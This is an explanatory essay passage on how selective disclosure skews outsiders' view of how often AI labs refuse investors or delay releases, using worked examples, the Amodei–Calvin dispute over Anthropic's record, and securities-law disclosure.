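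### The refusals nobody hears about

Some decisions are much more likely to become public than others. A lab that accepts a controversial investor usually has to name it eventually, but a lab often says nothing when it turns one down, because it may want the investor's goodwill or have promised to keep the talks secret. Some investors never ask because they expect a refusal.

If acceptances become public more often than refusals, outsiders can badly misjudge how often a lab refuses offers. Suppose a lab receives twenty contested offers, accepts ten and refuses ten. If nine of the acceptances and two of the refusals become public, the lab appears to have refused two offers out of eleven, or 18 percent, when it refused half.

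With releases, the distortion can be in the opposite direction. A lab has good reason to announce a delay that makes it look responsible and to keep quiet when it overrules staff who wanted more time. Suppose it delays three releases and announces all three, but overrules its testers to go ahead with twelve others, and two of those decisions leak. The public hears of three delays and two hurried releases, so the lab appears to have waited in 60 percent of cases when it actually waited in 20 percent.

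In October 2026, Anthropic's record was the subject of an argument between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, who scrutinizes AI companies for an advocacy group. Calvin had published nine criticisms of the company, including its $500 billion in computing deals and its retreat from a promise to slow down alone if it could not show that its models were safe. Amodei answered with a list of costly things Anthropic had done for safety, including its clash with the Pentagon and the delay to Mythos. Mowshowitz reproduces both lists. Both contain real decisions, but a reader who saw only one would form a very different view of the company depending on whose list it was.

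Companies also describe the same restraint differently to different audiences. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, while Amodei stresses in his November essay that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue and part of its lead. Investors want to hear that caution costs little and critics want to hear the opposite, so a lab's own estimate of what a refusal cost is less useful than the underlying figures.

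Securities law can require companies to disclose some decisions that would otherwise stay hidden. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), Anthropic's prospectus warned that safety measures could slow its progress and revenue growth, and gave the delayed training run as an example. OpenAI, as a private company, does not have to publish such warnings. Anthropic may therefore look more cautious than OpenAI in the public record partly because it has to disclose more.

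A better sample would include every decision, not just the famous ones. Evaluators inside a lab could record every planned release date, every request from testers for more time and every large investment offer, along with what the leaders decided. Anthropic has given outside evaluators such as METR access similar to that of employees, according to Johnson, though their job is to assess its models and safety practices, not its finances. Even if the list stayed confidential, a yearly summary would show how often a lab with money to spare had refused an investment or delayed a release.
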